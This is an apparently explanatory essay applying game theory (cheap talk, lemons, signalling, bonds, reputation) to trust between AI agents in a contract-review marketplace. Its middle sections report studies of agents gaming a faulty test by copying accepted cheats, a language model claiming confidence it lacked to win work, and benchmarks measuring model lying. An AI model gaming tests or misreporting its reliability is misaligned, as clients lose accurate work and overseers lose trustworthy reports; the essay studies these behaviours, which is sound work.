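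In this short version, the players think only about the current round. Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead, for games in which every equilibrium requires both sides to randomise over all their moves. Predictions are then substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", according to the abstract of the published version.

The proof depends on strict rationality, so it applies less well to AI agents. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a reviewer with two nearly equal options may choose either one, and a planner could learn the rough odds. Foster and Young also point out that the difficulty is in prediction by the players themselves. With some simple learning methods, the long-run frequencies stabilize even though neither player can predict the other's next move. A marketplace operator could therefore know that reviewers skim about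 a fifth of their contracts, even if no planner could tell which ones.

Players are better able to learn to predict each other when their interests coincide. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) replies to Nachbar that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every possible play. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to predict each other in a class of games that includes coordination games, in which both sides gain by making matching choices. A planner and an honest reviewer that wants its repeat business are closer to playing a coordination game than matching pennies.

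### Oracles that both sides can consult

Programs that try to predict each other face the same circularity. One program can often predict another by running a copy of it, but *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that this fails if the second program is also trying to predict the first. Each copy would have to run a copy of the other program, so neither program would finish.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this problem. A program can ask it whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given number. If the true probability is exactly that number, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

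With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that contains every strategy an ordinary program can carry out, and also the best replies to beliefs about that class. An agent can then assign some probability to whatever strategies the others use, even when the others are reasoning about it in the same way. But agents that don't know which game they are playing can get stuck. In matching pennies, for example, the matcher might repeat heads, heads, tails for ever while the other player always shows heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the time and could win every time by always showing heads, but it never tries this because it believes that leaving its routine would probably bring disaster. Leike and colleagues propose Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, acts on it for a while,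 and then picks again. Agents that all do this explore enough to end up playing close to best replies.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also explain why the impossibility results do not apply to their solution. Nachbar's result requires a non-random counterpart for every random strategy, and their class of strategies lacks some of these counterparts. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range, which the new setting does not allow. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that two moves have exactly equal value, a tie that Foster and Young showed would otherwise almost never occur.

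The solution therefore assumes that all the players use the same oracle, which no ordinary program can compute. A program can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but cannot determine how close the approximation is. A planner and a stranger's reviewer have no such shared oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) lets agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. An agent that regards itself as part of the world can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. This could help the planner if the reviewer runs on the same model. But the planner would have to find out how similar the two are, because an operator can give the same model quite different instructions. The general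 version of the theory again relies on reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth.

### Situations that have not arisen

Even a player that correctly predicts everything that happens may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. Leike and colleagues note that their agents do not generally learn how others would behave after histories that never occur, and that this is unavoidable when an agent starts out not knowing its environment. A hundred good summaries of short supply contracts are direct evidence about that kind of work, but whether they are evidence about work on a confidential merger agreement depends on how similar the planner assumes the two jobs are, and the record alone can't show how similar they are.

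Caution can make the gap permanent, because an agent that avoids a step it thinks might cause an irreversible loss never finds out whether it was right. The planner that needed 71% and refused the reviewer at 67.5% is in this position. Unless it sees a record of someone else's experience with the reviewer, it will keep refusing, whether or not the reviewer is good.

Many dealings are also too brief for long-run results to apply. A buyer that needs one meal or one repair has to choose a seller before seeing any of them deliver. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market from Microsoft, a consumer's AI agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, may negotiate, and then buys. Microsoft uses it to study, among other things, how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation and bias.

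### Conduct that depends on a hidden condition

A counterparty may follow a stable rule that depends on something the planner can't see. Suppose a dishonest reviewer hides awkward clauses only when the contract involves one of its operator's other customers, which happens once in 200 contracts. It would still have a clean record after 100 contracts about 61% of the time, so the planner would learn little from such a record.

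In the party game Werewolf, the hidden condition is each player's role. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. *WOLF* (2025) uses the game to test language models. The speaker, who knows whether a statement was deceptive, labels it, and the listeners label it by guessing. These labels make it possible to measure skill at lying separately from skill at detecting lies. The paper also reviews an earlier benchmark, MASK, on which larger models concealed their lies better but were not necessarily more honest.

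Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that the hidden condition can be what an agent has seen its teammates do, rather than a secret role or motive. Across 17 experiments, agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

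When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Comparing 94% with 7% overstates the effect of the example, because the teams' instructions also included a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. A cleaner comparison comes from an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

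| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A client who had tested gpt-4.1 with a record that showed no cheating would have expected it to cheat about 9% of the time. Adding one line of someone else's history to the record raised the actual rate to about 86%, and the client would not normally have access to that record.

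Rejecting the cheats was not enough to stop the copying. When an AI reviewer took over the labelling, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, which would fit the agents' own written reasoning, or the record may just show them a method that works. An honest teammate's warning in the team chat helped a lot if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

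In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All of them ran the same model under the same rule, so an agent's neighbours would have been a better guide to its conduct than its model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so predictions based on the first problem would have overestimated cheating.

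Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This model's good conduct when working alone did carry over to working with others, at least on these tasks. It is doubtful that this ranking of models holds elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The percentages therefore do not predict how agents would behave in contract review, where a reviewer seldom gets an automatic verdict.

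### An agent that changes between meetings

The strategies in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem can change a player's behavior any number of times, but they do so in response to what has happened in the game. An operator can change the agent for reasons unrelated to the agent's dealings with the planner, by switching to a cheaper model, rewriting its instructions or clearing its memory.

Vaid's experiments show how much instructions and memory can matter while the model stays the same. Including the sentence about acceptance in the instructions raised cheating from 6% to 44%. To test memory, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When it came in the same conversation as the first, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first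 agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An agent with the same name and model may therefore be noticeably more honest if its operator starts a new conversation for every job than if the operator lets conversations run on.

The planner can account for such changes, but its old evidence then loses value over time. Take the reviewer whose one checked summary raised the chance of good work from 67.5% to 79%. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that its operator replaces it with an agent of average quality for the directory. The chance that the planner is still dealing with the agent it checked falls to 60% after ten weeks and 34% after twenty-one. After twenty-one weeks, the chance that the next summary will be good is just below the 71% the planner needs, although nobody has seen the reviewer make a mistake.

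## Cheap claims and costly signals

Even without any history, the planner can ask the reviewer how good it is. Game theorists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody can check it, and it doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Such claims can still be informative, but how much they convey depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

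### What an interested party can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.)

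Suppose the quality of the reviewer's work is a number between 0 and 1, and the planner considers every value equally likely. The planner wants to estimate this number accurately to decide how much checking to do. The reviewer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, which would bring it better work, but no higher, because it would then get jobs it would botch. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the planner's estimate and the one that side prefers.

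The reviewer can't convey its exact quality. If the planner believed its claims, a reviewer of quality 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the planner learned to subtract 0.1, the reviewer would claim 0.7, and so on.

But it can honestly say "low" or "high". Let *a* be the dividing line. On hearing "low", the planner's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and on hearing "high" it is (1 + *a*)/2. A reviewer exactly on the line must find the two words equally good, so the estimate it would like has to lie halfway between them:

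*a* + 0.1 = *a*/2 + 1/4, which gives *a* = 0.3.

The planner's estimate is then either 0.15, after hearing "low", or 0.65, after hearing "high". A reviewer of quality 0.25 wants an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". Hearing one of these two words cuts the planner's average squared error by 63%. The upper range is more than twice as wide as the lower one because the temptation to exaggerate makes claims of high quality less precise.

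For any bias *b*, the line falls at 0.5 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when the bias is 0.25, and at that bias or higher the reviewer can convey nothing. Three ranges are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. Lecture slides from Columbia University state that, in general, any number of ranges below the maximum is also an equilibrium. That includes a single range, where the planner ignores what the reviewer says and the reviewer has no reason to say anything meaningful.

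The reviewer in this example does not want the planner to overrate it by much, but a reviewer that gets a flat fee and only wants the job would not mind being overrated by any amount. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that if the sender always prefers the same action by the receiver, every equilibrium is uninformative. Any words that won the job for a good reviewer would also win it for a bad one, so both would use them. Claims about strength in bargaining and before wars have the same problem. The planner can learn more by asking about things the reviewer has little reason to misstate, such as which file formats it reads.

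### A market in which quality stays hidden

If claims are uninformative, buyers have to judge each seller by the average. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that this can destroy a market even when every possible sale would benefit both sides. Its example is the used car market, where "lemons" are the bad cars.

In a rescaled version of Akerlof's used-car model, the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average. At a price *p* of 1 or less, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than *p* to them. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer. Above a price of 1, all the cars are for sale, but the average car is worth only 0.75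 to a buyer. The price always exceeds what the average car on offer is worth to a buyer, so nobody buys.

If all the cars were for sale, buyers would pay up to 0.75, and owners of cars better than 0.75 would withdraw. The average among the remaining cars is 0.375, so buyers would now pay only about 0.56, and more owners would withdraw. The price falls by a quarter each time, approaching zero, and the market collapses.

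Akerlof concluded from this that the harm done by people who pass off bad goods as good includes both what their victims lose and the honest business that never takes place because buyers stay away.

Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice their worth to the owners, all the cars would sell. Removing the worst cars can also prevent collapse. If quality ranges from 0.5 to 1, every owner will sell at a price of 1, and buyers will pay it because the average car is worth 1.125 to them. This is one reason for licensing, which Akerlof lists alongside guarantees and brand names as a way to counteract hidden quality. A directory that could exclude the worst reviewers would help the good ones as well as the customers.

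*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper on the Nobel prize shared by Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, uses a version of Akerlof's model with only two qualities. Sellers of high-quality goods leave if their goods are worth more to them than the average good is worth to a buyer. Suppose a careful summary is worth 6 to the planner and costs 4.5 to produce, while a weak one is worth 2 and costs 1. If half the reviewers are careful, the average summary is worth 4, which is less than a careful one costs to produce, so the careful reviewers leave. If three-quarters are careful, the average rises to 5 and they stay.

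Evidence from actual markets is harder to interpret. Akerlof used his model to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance at any price. In his model, each increase in the premium drives away the healthier applicants. He cites a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The gap fits his account, but retirement could also explain it, because most medical insurance was group insurance for people with jobs.

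### Skill listings as a market for lemons

Mittal argues that an agent's entry in a public directory shows only whether the agent lists a given skill. Listing a skill is free, so a weak agent can copy any entry that brings a good agent more work. Mittal proves that no set of free, unverified claims can separate weak agents from good ones in equilibrium, and callers end up treating every agent as average.

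In Mittal's model, this also removes the reason to improve. An operator that pays for a better model for its agent only slightly raises the average reliability of all the agents that list the skill, and callers can't tell that this operator was responsible. It bears the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit. Every operator reasons this way, so none invests and all the agents end up weak. If good operators have better options elsewhere, they may leave before that happens.

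Honest advertising requires a signal that costs more to fake than the faker would gain. Let *g* be the extra income an agent earns if callers believe it is reliable. Suppose agents can obtain a credential, for example by passing a difficult test. Mittal shows that callers can tell reliable agents from unreliable ones if the credential costs a reliable agent no more than *g* and an unreliable one more than *g*. If *g* is 3, a credential that costs a reliable agent 1 and an unreliable one 5 works. One that costs them 1 and 2 fails, because the unreliable agent would get it too.

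Mittal proposes much more detailed directory entries. An entry might record that the agent summarises indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark of a given size and date. It would also record that accuracy drops for texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the claim applies to one version of the model and expires after thirty days. The 0.91 figure is still cheap talk on its own. It becomes more credible if it comes with evidence that others can reproduce, or if a third party ran the test and certified the result.

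These results come from a model, not from measurements. Mittal also ran a simulation in which half the operators had invested in reliability at the start. Without verification, that share fell to nearly zero within a few rounds. When faking cost 1.5 times what it gained, 58% invested. But the simulation used no language models, and Mittal chose the reliabilities (0.55 and 0.92) in advance, so it shows only that the program matches the theorems. It isn't evidence that any actual directory has declined.

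In the model, callers also know nothing about an individual agent beyond its entry and any credential. A planner that has seen even one checked summary knows more, so full collapse is less likely where customers can judge results, though it remains plausible where they can't.

Another difficulty is that the condition deters only operators who know they are overclaiming, though a hard test would still expose an agent that is confidently wrong.

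### Agents that misstate their certainty

An agent that knows its limits may still hide them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that reports its confidence in each task and earns a fee whenever the user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can also do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. Some agents always report truthfully, while others want only to maximise their fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is, and she sees how the agent performs only if she delegates.

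Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by fee-seeking agents is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, so an agent could claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail and lose nothing. Agents sometimes have the opposite incentive, because the user turns down an agent that reports low confidence and so never sees it fail. In the model, agents hide their confidence about easy tasks only if the user thinks fewer than half of all agents are honest.

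They then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and 56% of those it would probably fail. If both kinds of task are equally common, a confident report raises the chance that a task is of the first kind from 50% to only about 64%, compared with 100% for an honest agent.

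The model bluffed less than is optimal in theory. In situations where a fee-seeking agent should always claim high confidence, the model did so for 72% of the hard tasks. It expected the user to accept a confident report only 68% of the time, but she always accepted. So a model that understood its position better might well have bluffed more.

In another experiment, the model judged its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly, and the incentives of the game raised this to 19. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right when it was asked directly and 74% in the game.

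Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports in the main experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent misreported, 71% of that loss would remain, because reports that sound alike for easy and hard tasks don't contain the information she needs. The experiment modeled the user as a formula and gave the agent no goal except earning fees, so these percentages do not carry over to commercial agents. It does establish that a model can predict that it will probably fail and still report otherwise when doing so gets it the work.

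Paying an agent only for success would not remove its incentive to make false claims, since a 20% chance of a fee is still better than no fee. The agent has to lose something when it makes a false claim if it is to be restrained.

### Signals that cost the able less

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a costly action can convey information that a free claim can't. In his model, an employer cannot observe which applicants produce 1 and which produce 2. An education of level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y*, in money, time and effort, and the more productive ones *y*/2. To isolate education's value as a signal, Spence assumes that it doesn't make anybody more productive.

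Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then choose either no education or exactly *y*\*, because stopping short of *y*\* or going beyond it adds cost without raising their pay. The less productive choose no education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. The more productive choose *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, and the employer finds that educated workers really are more productive.

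For the signal to work, it must cost less for those who have the quality, and the gain from sending it must lie between the two groups' costs. In Spence's example the gain is 1, and education at a level of 1.5 costs the more productive workers 0.75 and the less productive workers 1.5. Spence points out that if education came only in amounts of 1 and 3, it would not separate the two groups, because 1 is too little to deter the less productive workers and 3 costs the more productive workers more than they gain. Mittal's condition for honest advertising is the same, in different notation.

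Signalling can be wasteful. An education requirement of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the more productive applicants 0.95 instead of 0.55. If half the applicants belong to the more productive group, an employer without a signal would pay everyone the average of 1.5. With the signal, the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education and the rest get 1, so both groups would be better off without it. Spence accepts that sorting may still be worth the cost if it puts people in the right jobs, and a planner with an important contract would probably agree.

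A reviewer could send such a signal by publishing a sample of annotated contracts. Suppose a careful reviewer spends 0.05 on computing for each contract, while a weak one spends 0.1 because it has to pay a lawyer to correct its mistakes. If customers pay 1 more to a reviewer with a good sample, only the careful reviewer profits from publishing a sample of between 10 and 20 contracts.

If better AI tools halve both reviewers' costs, the planner can ask for a sample twice as long. But suppose anyone can rent a strong model that annotates a contract perfectly for 0.02. The weak reviewer's operator can use it for the sample and keep the cheap model for its customers. A sample of 15 contracts then costs either reviewer 0.3, so both publish one, and the planner learns nothing from it. A longer sample doesn't help, because the two costs stay equal at any length. To restore the difference, the planner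 would have to make sure that the same system produces the sample and does the work.

Customers might keep requiring the sample even after it stops being informative. If half the reviewers are careful, those with a sample earn the average of 1.5, while one without a sample earns 1 because customers assume it is weak. Each reviewer therefore keeps paying 0.3 to avoid losing 0.5. Spence describes job requirements that persist this way even though they convey no information.

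Even a signal that works as evidence of capability is weak evidence of intent. Spence notes that a signal can be informative for one kind of job and not another, because signaling costs may be related to one ability but not the next. People in Spence's model differ in only one respect, as Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) observe, whereas an agent's incentives and capability can vary separately. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, points out that a capable agent can pose as a weak one, but a weak agent can't necessarily produce what a capable one can. A demonstration of ability is therefore fairly hard to fake, but an agent that means harm may still be able to give a real one.

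A signal of capability can even be evidence of bad intent. Suppose 50 of 100 reviewers are capable, and ten of the 100 are thieves who sell what they read. If only a capable model can steal profitably, all ten thieves are among the 50 capable reviewers. A planner that uses work samples to select only capable reviewers then raises its chance of hiring a thief from 10% to 20%.

To signal good intent, a reviewer would have to do something that hurts a dishonest reviewer more than an honest one. For example, it could agree to work on a machine with no outside connection, which would deprive a thief of income but barely affect an honest reviewer. But this would not deter a reviewer that the supplier had paid to hide a clause, because it could still leave the clause out of its summary.

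### Screening with a bond

Unlike signaling, where the informed side moves first, screening starts with the uninformed side offering terms that lead different types to choose differently. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers that can't tell careful customers from accident-prone ones. An insurer can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a much lower price. Accident-prone customers choose full cover because they expect to need it, and careful customers accept partial cover because it is cheap, so each customer's choice reveals their risk.

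Rothschild and Stiglitz found that a single insurance policy for everybody could not last in their model, because a rival could offer slightly less cover for less money and attract only the careful customers. When insurers sell separate policies instead, the accident-prone customers get full cover, which the careful ones would also like but can't get at a fair price. If very few customers are accident-prone, the separate policies don't last either, because everyone would prefer a shared policy. A rival could then undercut that shared policy, so the market has no equilibrium.

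A planner can screen reviewers with a bond, a sum that the reviewer deposits and forfeits if its summary is found to be wrong. Suppose the fee is 2, every error is found, and the work costs the reviewer almost nothing. A careful reviewer that errs 10% of the time expects to earn 2 − 0.1*B* with a bond of *B*, so it accepts any bond up to 20. A weak reviewer that errs 50% of the time expects to earn 2 − 0.5*B*, so it refuses any bond above 4. With a bond of 10, the careful reviewer earns 1 on average and the weak one would lose 3, so only the careful one takes the job. If the planner also offers unimportant work for 0.5 without a bond, the weak reviewer will choose that.

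Education in Spence's model uses up resources, but a bond only transfers money, apart from the cost of tying that money up. A bond paid to the injured party also works like the guarantees Akerlof mentions, which move risk from the buyer to the seller. In the earlier example, a bad summary cost the company 10. If the company collects a bond of 10 whenever that happens, it no longer needs to be 71% sure of the reviewer.

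The company then has a reason to complain about good work, and the reviewer has to worry about the planner's honesty. If the planner successfully disputed one in five correct summaries, a careful reviewer would forfeit its bond 28% of the time. With a bond of 10, it would lose an average of 0.8 per job, so it would turn the job down. Bonds therefore need someone both sides trust to decide whether a summary was wrong.

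They also need errors to come to light. Rothschild and Stiglitz mention in a footnote that it can be hard to establish exactly what has happened to an insured person, and set the problem aside. A planner can't, because a fluent wrong summary gives no sign that anything is amiss. When errors come to light only some of the time, the bond has to rise to make up for it:

| Share of errors that come to light | Weak reviewer refuses bonds above | Careful reviewer accepts bonds up to |
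|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 80 | 400 |
| None | No limit | No limit |

At 5%, the planner would have to ask for a bond of more than 80 on a job that pays 2. Few small operators could afford that, however careful they were. If no errors come to light, both reviewers accept any bond, so the planner learns nothing from their acceptance.

A bond can fail to distinguish careful reviewers from weak ones if the careful reviewers' errors are detected more often. Suppose the careful reviewer flags the passages it is unsure of, so all its errors are detected, but only a fifth of the weak reviewer's errors are. Each then forfeits its bond on 10% of its jobs, and both accept any bond up to 20. The careful reviewer could earn more by flagging fewer passages.

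The reviewer's operator also needs to know roughly how often the reviewer errs. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that their results hold even if customers know their own risks only roughly, provided the customers' estimates are right on average. Operators that share their models' overconfidence would not meet this condition. An operator that believes its agent errs 10% of the time, when the true rate is 50%, will accept a bond of 10 and lose money until it discovers the mistake. In the meantime, the company gets compensation but still receives bad summaries.

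Rothschild and Stiglitz also assume that each customer holds only one policy, or that insurers know about all of them. The equivalent for bonds is that no operator may pledge the same money twice. If one deposit of 10 backed fifty jobs at once, an operator could cheat all fifty clients and forfeit only 10 in total.

A malicious counterparty with ample funds is harder to screen out, because it gains from the bad outcome itself. Suppose a supplier would pay a reviewer *V* to leave out a clause. The reviewer would collect *V* plus the fee of 2, and forfeit the bond if somebody noticed. To deter the reviewer, the expected forfeit for each omission (the bond times the chance of detection) must exceed *V* + 2. An honest reviewer that errs 10% of the time refuses the job once that amount exceeds 20. If *V* is more than 18, no bond can deter the bribed reviewer without also driving away the honest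 one. Better detection doesn't change this limit, because it raises the expected forfeit for both.

Raising the fee helps only slowly. At this error rate the fee must be more than *V*/9, so deterring a bribe of 100 takes a fee above 11, which is more than the 4 the company gained from a good summary. Honest reviewers that make fewer mistakes can accept larger bonds, so an error rate of 1% raises the limit on *V* from 18 to 198.

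A separate, much larger penalty for proven fraud would also deter the bribed reviewer without frightening off the honest one, as long as honest reviewers were confident nobody would mistake their errors for fraud. But somebody would have to decide whether a reviewer left out the clause on purpose, and the summary looks the same either way.

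## How reputation works and what it depends on

A reputation is a record of past conduct, attached to an identity, that others use to decide how to treat its owner. Like a bond, a good reputation can deter a reviewer from cheating by giving it something to lose. If clients stop hiring a reviewer once they learn that it cheated, it loses all the profit its reputation would have brought, which may be far more than any bond it could afford.

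### Informing clients and restraining reviewers

A reputation can help clients tell whether a reviewer is selfish, and it can give a selfish reviewer a reason to behave well. The second effect weakens the first, because the more selfish reviewers behave well to protect their reputations, the less clients learn about who is selfish.

Suppose 10% of reviewers are honest by disposition and always read closely, and clients can check afterwards whether a reviewer read closely. If the others read closely half the time, five close readings in a row raise the probability that a reviewer is honest from 10% to 78%. If concern for their reputation makes the others read closely 95% of the time, the same record raises it only to about 13%. The client is still better off in the second case, because the chance that the reviewer reads closely on the sixth job is 96% instead of 89%.

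A client can therefore rely on a reviewer's reputation even if it reveals little about the reviewer's type, but only while the reviewer still has a reason to protect that reputation. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, that reason disappeared in the last round. A record of correct work, like a work sample, is better evidence of capability than of honesty.

### The chain-store game

The first formal models of reputation were about a chain store that wants to scare off competitors. The chain has a shop in each of many towns, and local rivals decide, one town at a time, whether to open their own. If a rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets 2. If it enters and the chain shares the market, the rival gets 0.5 and the chain gets 0. If it enters and the chain starts a price war, the rival loses 0.5 and the chain loses 1.

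The economist Reinhard Selten showed that in theory the chain would not fight the first few rivals to frighten the rest, though one would expect it to. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares the market. The rival in the second-last town knows that a fight there could not change what happens in the last one, so it expects the chain to share as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this argument makes past behaviour useless as a guide. A rival that had watched the chain fight every earlier entrant would still expect it to share.

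A small doubt about the chain's type is enough to change this. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assume that the chain may be "strong", meaning that it enjoys fighting and always does so. A "weak" chain has the payoffs above. If rivals start with a 10% belief that the chain is strong, the game goes as follows:

| Towns left | What a weak chain would do if a rival entered | What the rival does |
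|---|---|---|
| Five or more | Fight | Stays out |
| Four | Fight 78% of the time | Stays out |
| Three | Fight a third of the time | Enters |
| Two, if the chain fought in the town before | Fight a third of the time | Is indifferent |
| One | Share | Enters, unless it is at least 50% sure that the chain is strong |

With three towns left, the rival faces a 40% chance of a fight (10% that the chain is strong and fights, plus 30% that it is weak and fights), so it gains 0.1 on average by entering. If the chain then shares the market, everybody knows it is weak. If it fights, the probability that it is strong rises from 10% to 25% by Bayes' rule. A weak chain can't fight every time at this stage, because then the next rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway.

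The uncertain phase at the end doesn't get longer when there are more towns. With 1,000 towns, the first 997 rivals stay out. Even if rivals put the chance that the chain was strong at only one in a thousand, they would stay out as long as more than ten towns were left.

Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a model in which fighting always costs the chain money, but rivals suspect that the chain may follow a simple rule such as always fighting. They also find that a reputation is worth more to an owner that can use it for longer and cares more about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a weak chain with the payoffs above gives in to the first entrant if it values next period's profit at less than a third of this period's. An operator that plans to withdraw its reviewer next month has a similarly weak reason to protect the reviewer's reputation.

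Clear examples of this are hard to find in practice. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used in the early twentieth century to undercut new competitors, but acknowledge that the lines may not have been trying to deter later competitors.

### How long honesty can go unrewarded

The chain-store results depend on which unusual types the rivals consider possible. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows a result that holds for a wide range of beliefs. In its model, a seller stays in the market while each buyer deals with it once, after seeing everything it has done before. If buyers give some positive probability, however small, to the seller being a type that always behaves the way it would most like to promise, then a patient enough seller earns almost as much in every equilibrium as it would if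 it could make that promise binding.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof, similar to the earlier argument that a grain of truth limits how often the planner can be surprised. Suppose buyers think there is a 1% chance that the seller is always honest, and rely on it only if they expect honest conduct with a probability above 71%, the planner's threshold. Whenever a buyer gives honest conduct a probability of 71% or less and then observes it, the probability of the always-honest type grows by a factor of at least 1/0.71. It can't exceed 100%, so the number of such periods is at most

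log 0.01 / log 0.71 ≈ 13.4.

A seller that is honest every time can therefore go unrewarded in at most 13 periods. If buyers had started with a belief of only 0.1%, the limit would be 20.

These periods may still be expensive. Suppose they all come at the start and earn the seller nothing. A seller that values next period's profit at 99% of today's keeps 88% of what it would have earned if buyers had trusted it from the beginning. If it values next period's profit at 95% of today's, it keeps 51%.

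Wolitzky adds that steady honesty convinces buyers that the seller will keep behaving honestly, without convincing them that it is the always-honest type. The result also does not imply that the seller is always honest in equilibrium, because it may earn even more by cheating occasionally.

### When nobody tries the newcomer

The limit of 13 periods assumes that buyers see how the seller behaves in every period, even when they do not rely on it. That makes sense if both sides move at the same time. But the planner first decides whether to hire the reviewer, and if it does not, there is no behavior to observe.

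Suppose the planner gives the reviewer a 1% chance of being honest and expects it to cheat otherwise. The planner turns it down, and so does every later client, because none of them has any new information. The reviewer never gets to the first of its 13 periods, however patient and honest it is. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modification in games like this, because an observer may be unable to tell one strategy from another. The chain store didn't have this problem because it profited when rivals stayed away, while a reviewer earns nothing when clients do.

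A single client that deals with the reviewer for a long time may also remain unconvinced. Wolitzky explains that the client can suspect that the reviewer will behave well only until it is trusted. Good work on minor contracts would not remove this suspicion, however many there were, because a reviewer with that plan would do them well too. Reputation can work again if what each side observes is noisy enough, because the client then occasionally sees how the reviewer responds to being trusted.

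### Reputations that wear out

Clients usually see a reviewer's results but not how it worked, and even careful reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a careful reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and one that skims is wrong 60% of the time. If clients are 99% sure that a reviewer is the careful type and think the other type skims, one wrong summary lowers their confidence to 89%. They would mostly blame bad luck and keep hiring it. A selfish reviewer with this reputation can therefore skim now and then with little risk of losing clients.

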